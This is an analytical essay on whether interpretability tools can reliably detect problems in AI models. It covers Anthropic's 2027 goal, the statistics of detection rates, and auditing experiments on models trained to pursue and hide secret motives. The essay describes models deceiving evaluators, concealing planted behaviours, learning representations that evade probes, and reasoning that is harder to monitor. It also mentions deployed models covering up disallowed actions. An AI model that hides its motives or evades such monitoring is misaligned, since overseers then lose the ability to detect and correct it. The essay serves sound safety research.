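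Repeated scanning does the same damage more slowly. Suppose a developer scans a model, then changes the training and rescans whenever the scan finds something. If the changes never remove deception, only change how the model represents it, a deceptive model might have an independent 40% chance of passing each scan. It would then have a 78% chance of passing at least once in three scans and a 92% chance in five. An aligned model would almost always pass within three. If half the models were deceptive to begin with, a pass within three scans would leave about a 44% chance of deception, and a pass within five would leave 48%, close to the original 50%.

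A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit of information, though a detailed report reveals more. But direct training uses the score to correct billions of weights at every step. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei called these two kinds of pressure "manual" and "automated" and worried much less about the manual kind.

The rules do not fit the medical comparison well. A doctor chooses a drug for its effect on the disease, and a tumour does not usually adapt to evade the scanner. In Amodei's loop of scan, treatment and rescan, each result that changes the training makes later scans less independent as a check. Developers could limit this by using some tools during training and saving others for a final examination, but that helps only if the reserved tools make different mistakes.

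### What kind of promise this is

Amodei has softened his rule against using interpretability in training. In August 2023 he said that "we should never train for interpretability". In November 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one would "generally" want to keep the two separate, and in April 2025 he said developers should be "very hesitant" to train on interpretability in production. This last version is a recommendation and doesn't cover research models. Exempting them is sensible, since researchers need to find out what such training does, but it makes the rule easier to keep.

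Outsiders could partly verify that interpretability remains an independent check if Anthropic published the right facts. Anthropic could state in a system card whether it used any interpretability result in the loss or reward of a production model, and the embedded evaluators it has begun to admit could confirm this. The rule about repeated scans is harder to check because Amodei never said how many were too many. Anthropic would have to set a limit before a training run and then publish how many times it had used the results to adjust the training.

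The strongest challenge to the rule comes from Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In February 2026 he wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that this was a normal area of safety research, and that he and researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme had worked on it. The rule applies to production models, so these experiments do not break it. Nanda also considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in system cards "experimental and non-load-bearing", meaning that no safety conclusion yet depended on it. If he is right, the rule mostly protects a test that Anthropic hopes to have later.

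Nanda argued that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and saw no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but not for internals. Some aims may be easier to specify in terms of internals, for instance that a model's good behaviour should not be due to it detecting that it is being watched. He also doubted that a model would always learn to evade the probe, because training tends to find the easiest solution, and another solution that developers would accept may be easier than evasion. He was more worried about retraining the probe repeatedly, say every 100 steps, because the model might end up with representations that no probe can read.

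A commenter on Nanda's post defended the rule on the grounds that training on a model's internal activity would leave developers with nothing further to check. After training on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and after training on the reasoning too, they can still check its internal activity. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that training which makes one kind of probe unreliable may leave others working. Both are guessing how models respond to training, and experiments could show who is closer to right. Until they do, the cautious course is to keep at least one good tool out of production training, which is compatible with most of the research Nanda wants.

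The same commenter feared that companies would assume a useful method was harmless until somebody proved otherwise, and claimed that Anthropic had originally trained against its models' written reasoning. A company might also keep the rule because breaking it would be inconvenient. Nanda thought that using internals would be "a massive pain" in the complicated systems that train frontier models, although another commenter guessed that the basic change would take a few days. If Nanda is right, the fact that a company has kept the rule may be weak evidence of restraint.

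### Whether a large network is too complex to explain

The month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the programme is wrong to start from a network's individual parts. They wrote that large networks are complex systems like the weather, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce patterns that no single part contains. Meteorologists do not forecast by following each molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up neurons. Just as a driver often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, a model may have no short chain of reasons that a person could follow.

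Their most precise argument compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If that explanation captured everything the model did, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. The explanation must therefore leave something out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

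This is a serious objection to the strong guarantees of 2023, because a summary that drops rare cases could not provide them. It is a weaker objection to the medical comparison, because a doctor can find a broken bone without explaining the whole body. A short test can answer one question about a very complicated system, as a breath test does when it measures a driver's alcohol level. The objection still applies if the harmful behaviour is a rare case that the test has not covered.

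Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited past failures in interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences seemed to mean something quite different on another. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns on more than a decade of work were "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh, because researchers have since traced circuits and altered them with predictable results, but the failures are real and similar to those of sparse autoencoders.

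They overstated one piece of evidence. In the newsletter edition, they wrote that Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of its mechanistic interpretability work. The version on the website of AI Frontiers, the publisher, says that DeepMind researchers had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, their leading approach. That does not necessarily mean DeepMind had given up on the field.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks has used in his research, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that are associated with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns without first tracing circuits. In their article, they argue that Amodei's MRI comparison supports this approach, since an MRI shows blood flow in brain regions and cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

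Olah had answered much of this six months earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He agreed that the important questions concern a network's large-scale behaviour, so the disagreement is mostly about how to answer them. He said that if interpretability succeeded in its present form, it would be a kind of microbiology, while people want something closer to anatomy. But he thought researchers have to separate a network's small parts, which superposition mixes together, before they can see the larger structure.

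He also thought that the comparison with brains makes the problem look harder than it is. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* uses the brain to explain why models are mysterious and admits that neuroscientists are nowhere near fully understanding it. But Olah's team can record every neuron in a network, change any connection and then put it back, which neuroscientists cannot do with a person's brain. His colleague Joshua Batson drew on the same advantage in March when he told Fortune (2025) that "in another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people do, though he did not say how anyone would compare the two.

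Two other replies address the question underlying the dispute, whether networks contain explanations people can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesize that they do, and that researchers can extract them. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect the opposite, that human-sized explanations may not exist. A reader of the article studied a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and found that removing 13 of 15 features had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Of five groups of features that became active together, three had between two and seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. One experiment on a small model settles little, but it suggests that tools built for the bottom-up approach can find the larger patterns that its critics want.

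Practitioners have since moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress in ambitious reverse engineering, including their own, had been disappointing. They now want researchers to test themselves on tasks with a checkable result, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism.

Amodei's position falls between the two camps. He wants to read broad features, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, but he told Patel that comparing scans of dangerous models with scans of other models would not be enough, because the point was to understand the circuits underneath. If researchers gave up on the circuits, they would have only patterns that usually accompany bad behaviour, and they could trust a scan only as far as they had tested it on models known to be bad.

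### How anyone would confirm a diagnosis

A hospital can check a scan's accuracy by comparing its results with biopsies, surgical findings or patients' later health. With enough confirmed cases, doctors can work out how many sick people the scan detects and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. To get the same two figures for a deception scan, researchers need models they know are deceptive and models they know are not.

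In April 2025 the only confirmed deceptive models were ones that researchers had made deceptive themselves. Amodei wrote that experiments could get models to lie when researchers guided the training "in a somewhat artificial way", and that ordinary models sometimes did something like cheating on a test. But nobody had evidence of a general intent to deceive people for power. He wrote that solid real-world evidence was lacking because it is hard to catch a model in the act without seeing its thoughts. Researchers may therefore need a working scan to confirm the cases they need to prove that the scan works.

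His story about the neuroscientist has the same problem. The scan was convincing because everyone in the man's life said the diagnosis was obvious from what they knew of his behaviour. If a deceptive model behaves perfectly, nobody can use its behaviour to confirm what a scan finds.

Researchers can partly work around this problem by planting a flaw. Amodei's essay describes an experiment in which a red team gave a model a hidden problem and several blue teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is like testing a scanner on a dummy with a lump of known size inside. The experiment shows that the tools can help find a planted flaw, but a flaw that arises on its own may look different.

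Researchers can also switch on a suspected cause, which doctors mostly cannot do. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when his team forced one deception feature to be active, Claude started lying. That is good evidence that the feature can cause lies, but it does not show that every lie depends on it. A model could deceive in another way while the feature is inactive. The feature also becomes active when the model reads about people lying, so a scan might flag a model that is only reading a novel about a swindler.

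The best way to confirm a scan's diagnosis would be to test a prediction based on it. Suppose a scan suggests that a model will sabotage its work when it believes nobody will review it. Researchers could create that situation and watch what the model does. If it sabotages the work, they have confirmed the diagnosis from its behavior, and anyone can inspect the result. By repeating such tests often enough, they will learn what share of the scans' warnings are correct.

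Researchers will not learn how many deceptive models an interpretability scan misses. A clean scan doesn't point to any particular situation in which to test the model, and a good deceiver would pass whatever general tests they tried. Amodei wrote in a footnote that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and a scan's prediction could provide that evidence if testing confirmed it. But clearing a model for release requires knowing the miss rate, which determines how much a clean result is worth, and nobody knows how to measure it.

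## The goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027

In the essay of 24 April 2025 that described the scan, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". He did not define any of the terms in that goal, though his own inner quotation marks make it look like the name of a milestone.

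### Strict and loose readings

Every term in the goal has a demanding reading and an easy one.

| Term | Strict reading | Loose reading | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "interpretability" | The analysis of features and circuits finds the problem by itself | Any method that reads internal activity helps to find it | The same investigation, run with and without the tools |
| "reliably" | Very few misses and very few false alarms, on unfamiliar models too | Right more often than not | Both error rates, published and repeated by another team |
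| "detect" | Find a problem that nobody has noticed, before release | Confirm or explain a problem that somebody has reported | Dated predictions, lodged before anyone sees the behaviour |
| "most" | More than half of everything wrong with the model | More than half of a list that the testers drew up | For the strict reading, a count that nobody has; for the loose one, a test on planted flaws |
| "model problems" | Every kind Amodei mentions, in the most capable models | A few well-known kinds, in any model | A list of problems and models, published before the test |
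| "by 2027" | Before 1 January 2027 | By 31 December 2027 | A statement from Anthropic |

The goal contains six terms that can each be read in two ways, which gives 64 possible versions. Anthropic had nearly met the easiest version before announcing the goal, because several teams, some using interpretability tools, had already found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. To meet the hardest version, Anthropic would need a tool by the end of 2026 that could find more than half of all the problems in its best model, unaided and before release, and no outsider could confirm that it had succeeded.

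How "interpretability" is defined matters because the more ambitious tools have not always been more useful. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers who tried to use feature maps for practical jobs such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. If a linear probe catches the lies, Anthropic could meet the loose version of the goal without understanding any circuits. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, left interpretability out of the goal and reported that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems, which the company could do with behavioural tests alone.

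Anthropic could measure what interpretability tools contribute by giving two equally skilled groups the same models and the same number of days, but letting only one group see the models' internals. If the group with access found 15 of 20 flaws and the other found 14, the tools would have helped find at most one more flaw, and the difference might be luck. An announcement that investigators using interpretability had found 75% of the flaws would be true, but misleading if it omitted that the other group had found 70% without it.

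"Detect" could cover work that begins after something has gone wrong. Lindsey says his team changed priorities partly because of a growing need for forensic investigation. Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The answer may help developers prevent the next incident, but in these cases somebody already knows there is a problem, so a tool could be excellent at explaining incidents without giving any warning of them.

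The hardest term to define may be "model problems". Besides deception and power-seeking, the essay covers jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge, weaknesses in a model's abilities "and much more". These are different kinds of problems, and the share a tool detects depends on how testers count them. If a model has 10 harmful tendencies and 10,000 working jailbreaks, a tool that finds all the tendencies but no jailbreaks has found 0.1% of the problems. If the testers count all the jailbreaks as one problem, the same tool has found 10 out of 11, or 91%. Neither count gives extra weight to the problems that could do the most harm.

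### The bet on 2030 to 2035

A few paragraphs before stating the goal, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would become a reliable diagnostic for even "very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between April 2030 and April 2035. Even the later deadline for the goal is more than two years before April 2030.

The two statements are consistent if they describe different achievements. Noticing that something is wrong is easier than diagnosing it, and a tool that finds most problems can still miss many. The models of 2027 might also be easier to examine than the "very advanced AI" of the forecast, but this seems to conflict with Amodei's next paragraph, where he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, the best models of 2027 would already be very advanced, and reliably detecting most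 of their problems would achieve much of what he expected in 2030 or later.

They are also consistent if the goal was a stretch. If a "strong" bet means an 80% chance of success by April 2035, and the monthly chance of success stays constant until it comes, the chance of having the tool would be about 24% by 1 January 2027 and 35% by the end of that year. Amodei presumably thought early success less likely than this, since he named five years as the near end of his range. A research team can sensibly aim for something it has a one-in-four chance of achieving, but a government or customer who hears of the goal would want to know the odds, and he gave none. Anthropic did state its confidence in an interpretability goal that it set in February 2026 and later moved to its *Previous goals* (2026), which lists that confidence as "moderate".

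Neither statement commits Anthropic to do anything. The forecast is Amodei's personal bet, and if it fails he can point out that he based it on the trajectory in 2025. The goal is the company's, but it is still only a goal. Amodei came closest to a commitment when he said that Anthropic was "doubling down" and also investing in interpretability start-ups. He gave no budget or staff numbers, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic increased its investment.

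The forecast has since gained some support. In autumn 2026 Cammarata claimed that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the outlook may be far better than he had feared. thezvi replied that this does not mean interpretability will soon be solved, and that an apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable was not a like-for-like comparison. Even a complete understanding of a model's parts would not show which combinations of them amount to a problem. Amodei had conceded a related point in 2025, that researchers who knew every concept and circuit in a model would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk.

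### The missing denominator

To say that a tool detects most of a model's problems, somebody has to know how many problems the model has, and nobody knows that for any real model. A team that finds 30 problems in a new model may have found 30 out of 35, or 30 out of 3,000.

Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their method offers a partial solution. Suppose two teams search the same model independently. One finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 problems are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found half of all the problems, there are about 20, and the two teams together have found 16 of them, or 80%. But this works only if all the problems are about equally easy to find and the teams don't tend to miss the same ones. The estimate leaves out any problems that neither team's tools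 can detect, however many there are, and a deceptive model would have problems of this kind.

With planted flaws the testers know the denominator, because they made it. Imagine that an outside group trains 20 copies of a model, each with a different flaw, and that Anthropic's team finds 15 of them. The observed rate, p, is 75%. A standard formula for small samples, Wilson's, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

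(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of flaws, here 20, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range runs from about 53% to 89%. The team could just about claim "most". With 14 flaws found instead of 15, the range would be 48% to 85%, and the tool's true rate might be below half. A test with 200 flaws, of which the team found 150, would narrow the range to between 69% and 80%, but somebody would have to train ten times as many flawed models.

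The formula accounts only for luck. It assumes that the 20 flaws are a random sample of the flaws that matter, but they are the ones that a particular group of people thought of and knew how to make. Perhaps the 15 that the team found were simple habits, such as flattering the user, and the 5 that it missed came from training models to hide what they were doing. The tool's record on hidden flaws would then be 0 out of 5, which is consistent with any true detection rate up to about 43%. If the tool finds every simple flaw and no hidden one, and 80% of the flaws that arise naturally in a later model are hidden, it will find only 20% of that model's flaws, even though the 75% was measured correctly on the test flaws.

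Anthropic could get some evidence of how well its tools detect natural flaws by recording everything they flag before each release. A year later, it would compare this record with the problems that users, testers and outside researchers had since found. If the tools had flagged 10 of 40 such problems, the detection rate would be 25%. These would be real flaws that nobody had designed with the tools in mind, but the rate would leave out problems that stayed hidden all year, so it could make the tools look better or worse than they are.

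### What false alarms do to "reliably"

Finding 15 of 20 flaws is much less impressive if the team submitted 60 suspicions, because three-quarters of them would be wrong. If a colleague needs two days to check each one, checking them all takes 120 working days, 90 of them spent on false leads. After a few rounds of this, colleagues may also stop checking carefully.

In its February 2026 goal, Anthropic warned that applying interpretability techniques to new frontier models might take longer than the period before their first release. Even without false leads, researchers could then find a problem too late to inform the decision to release the model.

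Planted flaws are also of limited use for measuring false alarms. When a team reports a problem that nobody planted, the report is scored as wrong, but the team may have found a real problem left by the model's ordinary training. Trying to provoke the suspected behaviour may not settle the question, because a model that behaves well could be hiding the problem. Testers therefore know the right answer for little beyond the flaws they planted, yet showing that detection is reliable requires the rates of both missed problems and false alarms.

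Amodei also did not say what level of reliability he meant. The next month, Neel Nanda guessed that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he was unsure of the definition. A test with 20 planted flaws could not show anything close to that. Even if a team found all 20, the result would rule out only true detection rates below about 84%. To rule out rates below 99.9%, the team would have to find more than 3,800 planted flaws without missing one.

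### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Nanda's figure comes from an argument about what to expect from interpretability, which he published in a personal capacity in May 2025. He did not think that current research, on interpretability or anything else, would produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He had once accepted the common argument that developers must look inside a model because a deceptive one can fake its outputs. He now believed that people who made this argument applied a double standard, because they saw the deep flaws in behavioural testing but assumed that interpretability had none as serious.

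Nanda said that sparse autoencoders make errors and often miss things, and that researchers can misread the features they do find. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he wasn't sure. A clever model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. Researchers would also have to know how much of a model they must understand to prove that it contains no deception, and he asked whether that was 90%, 99% or 99.99%. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that people would learn little from finding nothing. He was not very confident in these views, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might one day change the field in ways he could not foresee.

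Nanda originally wrote the piece to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. When he read Amodei's essay more closely, he saw that it did not explicitly make that claim, so he apologised and changed the framing, but he stood by his argument. Amodei had written in a footnote that he did not "intend to imply that interpretability is our only risk mitigation tool", and had acknowledged in another that developers can learn things by interacting with a model. The two still disagree about whether interpretability is a realistic route to high reliability.

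Nanda wanted developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Probes take so little compute that developers can run them on everything a model does, and when a probe flags something, it can trigger a more intensive check, such as having another model read the written reasoning. Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests. Researchers might alter a model's internal sense of whether it is being tested and then see how it behaves. And if a model did something strange, such as putting a security hole in important code, researchers could use the tools to find possible explanations for others to verify.

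Amodei's 2027 goal concerns how many model problems interpretability can detect by itself, but the value of interpretability to a developer depends on how many problems it catches that other methods miss. In a hypothetical example, behavioural tests catch 70% of problems, a monitor that reads written reasoning catches 60%, and an internal probe catches 50%. If their misses are unrelated, the tests and the monitor together miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of problems, and adding the probe reduces this to 6%. The probe falls short of the 2027 goal because it doesn't catch most problems, but it halves the number that get through. A probe that caught 90% could meet the goal and still add nothing, if the other methods already caught the same problems.

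Nanda was writing about superintelligent systems and very high reliability, while Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in the models that would exist about two years later, so his argument does not show that the 2027 goal was out of reach. It is a reason not to treat a scan that finds no problems as sufficient grounds for releasing a model, though readers could easily think that meeting the goal would make such a scan sufficient.

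Nanda thought that monitoring written reasoning was probably an easier gain than interpretability for early powerful systems. That judgement looks weaker now. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the monitor in the example above caught 30% of problems instead of 60%, the tests and the monitor would together miss 21%, and the probe would prevent 10.5 percentage points of that instead of 6. Nanda's case for using several layers still holds, but the layers that examine the model's internals become more important.

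### What Anthropic's leaders have said since

Later statements by Amodei and the company mostly set a lower target than detecting "most" problems, or no target at all. In February 2026 Amodei gave Patel a second long interview. Its chapter headings include scaling, continual learning, the profits of AI companies, regulation and rivalry with China. thezvi went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* and found "essentially no talk about alignment at all". Patel chose most of the subjects, so the omission is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities.

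On 19 February 2026, Anthropic published a less demanding interpretability goal with an earlier deadline. By 1 October, it aimed to use interpretability in its alignment assessments so that it "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". One useful finding might count as meaningful signal, which is far less than detecting most model problems. Unlike the 2027 goal, however, this one addressed what interpretability adds to other methods. The text does not mention the 2027 goal, so it is unclear whether Anthropic meant the new goal as a step towards it or a substitute for it. Anthropic (2026) retired the October goal on 19 October, while calling interpretability an important part of its assessments, and its roadmap then contained no dated goal for interpretability.

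In his autumn essays, Amodei treats the subject as a matter of degree. In September, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Someone who expected a reliable detector by the end of 2027 would have had less reason to ask for that time, though he was writing about alignment in general and had already worried in 2025 that AI would outpace interpretability. In November, he wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, how carefully they train it, and whether they are willing to hold it back, but he did not say how well they would need to see inside it.

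On 27 November 2026, the interpretability team's own page stated an aim with no deadline. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to explain how language models behave, and so to find problems "that are hard to see from the outside", such as a model that gives one line of reasoning but follows another. This aim is arguably better chosen than the 2027 goal, because problems that are plain from the outside can be found without looking inside the model. It is also much easier to meet, because it does not include the words "most" or "reliably", and finding two or three such problems would be enough.

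In a post on 3 December, Lindsey, speaking as a team member, described the new priorities as monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team's turn away from full understanding need not count against the 2027 goal, which never required it. Lindsey also describes a present need to catch misbehaviour as it happens in training and deployment, which is close to what Amodei promised to aim for. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year, so the deadline was either four weeks or almost thirteen months away when the post appeared. Lindsey expects the work to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a period that runs to June 2028 and so includes the later deadline.

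## What tests of detection have shown

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment that Amodei cited in his essay a month later. They trained a model to pursue a secret motive and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have since repeated this auditing game with AI investigators and newer tools. They have also tried interpretability on dozens of other deliberately flawed models, and on Claude models before release.

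### A planted motive, and how investigators found it

The model in the game was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model. Its hidden motive was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers planted this motive. They first trained the model on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 things all reward models wrongly prefer. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as answers that avoid recommending a doctor. Then they taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an investigator had to discover the underlying motive,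 not just notice a preference such as the chocolate.

Four teams are too few to estimate reliably how often such a search succeeds. Even if all four had been equally skilled and had used the same tools, three successes would be consistent with any true rate between about 30% and 95%, by the formula given earlier for planted flaws. The same people also cannot play the game again, because they already know the answer.

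In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). A single agent found the motive 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents side by side and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They developed and tested the agent on the same game, so it may do worse elsewhere.

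Bricken and colleagues concluded that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. Agents succeeded with an interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, trained on the flawed model's training data, including its invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text in that data, and they write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

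The game therefore supports Amodei's comparison with a brain scan less than it first seems to. A developer has its own training data, so searching it is a good way to audit a model. But a motive that develops during training may not be described in any document, so a search might find nothing.

### Turning activations into sentences

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced on 7 May 2026, can work without the incriminating documents. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, an activation verbaliser, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. The second sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training tries to reduce the average of

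‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the two. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry a lot of information about the original. The researchers measure quality on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy. Their autoencoders began at 0.3 to 0.4 and ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this mainly by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They had asked that model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. They admit that this training builds unknown biases into the descriptions.

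To test whether the descriptions help an auditor, the researchers returned to the Haiku model with the hidden motive. Their investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no information about the game. They trained the new autoencoder on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that agents with the autoencoder and no access to the training data found the motive between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoder found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

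In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of the activations behind the answer, and found a description of the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Such wins are better evidence for the 2023 argument than the original game, because the agent read the motive from the model's activations and had no documents to search.

The test covered one motive in one model, and the researchers knew where to look. They read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular preferences but not the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The tool also helped agents connect the model's odd habits more than it helped them find new ones. When agents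 could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well without the tool, and adding it did not improve their results.

The scoring also warrants some caution. A Claude model scored the agents' reports with a rubric that the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand. The researchers also extended an older rubric because it gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. The change is reasonable, since the older rubric favoured evidence from training data, but it also gave more credit to the kind of evidence the new tool produces.

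Sparse autoencoders did not reliably raise the success rate in any condition. Those trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Some of the descriptions are invented. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Readers can check that error against the couplet, but they can't check a false statement about the model's intentions in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about details. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Longer training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

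*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes and tests an explanation. Training rewards details that distinguish one activation from another, but those details may not distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one. In the test, a scoring model ranked the true account above an account of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was instead a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, the model ranked the true account higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A description can therefore match the right activation but be wrong about what an auditor wants to know, such as whether the model meant to deceive.

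*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against another objection, that the verbaliser may ignore the activation and guess from the surrounding text. Researchers gave exactly the same text to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The verbaliser's descriptions differed from copy to copy, which the text alone cannot explain. The researchers had not retrained the verbaliser for the altered copies, which matters because training a new one for each would cost more than the audit.

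Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the edited text back into an activation, and added the difference to the model's activity. Odd answers became much more common, so the description had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

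*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reported extensions that read several layers and positions at once and produce fewer false claims. Mossing had also worked on the original method. The paper's new auditing tests include catching a model that makes something up without saying so. Every test score improved early in training, but some got worse with further training, so developers cannot improve the tool simply by training it longer.

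The tool is practical for examining a single suspicious transcript, but it requires too much computation to monitor everything a model does during training. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing a 10,000-token transcript in full takes about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts.

The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool from Anthropic's team, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how a small change in each number in one set would alter each number in another. The researchers average these tables over many positions in a text to get one linear map per layer. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 notes that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into groups and mostly discards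 the groups that give poor readings. It revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. These results are preliminary, and they do not show whether an auditor could use the lens to find a hidden motive.

### Fifty-six flawed models

Results from a single model may depend on how its makers planted the flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, built 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by two methods, training some copies on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again by two methods. The tougher one, KTO, used confessions as examples of what not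 to do.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it wrote down ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

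| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or alters internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many text openings for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | No | 30.9% |
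| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. Interpretability helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On these, the five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the tougher training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

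Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models as a whole, although they helped in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. An agent using plain chat discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

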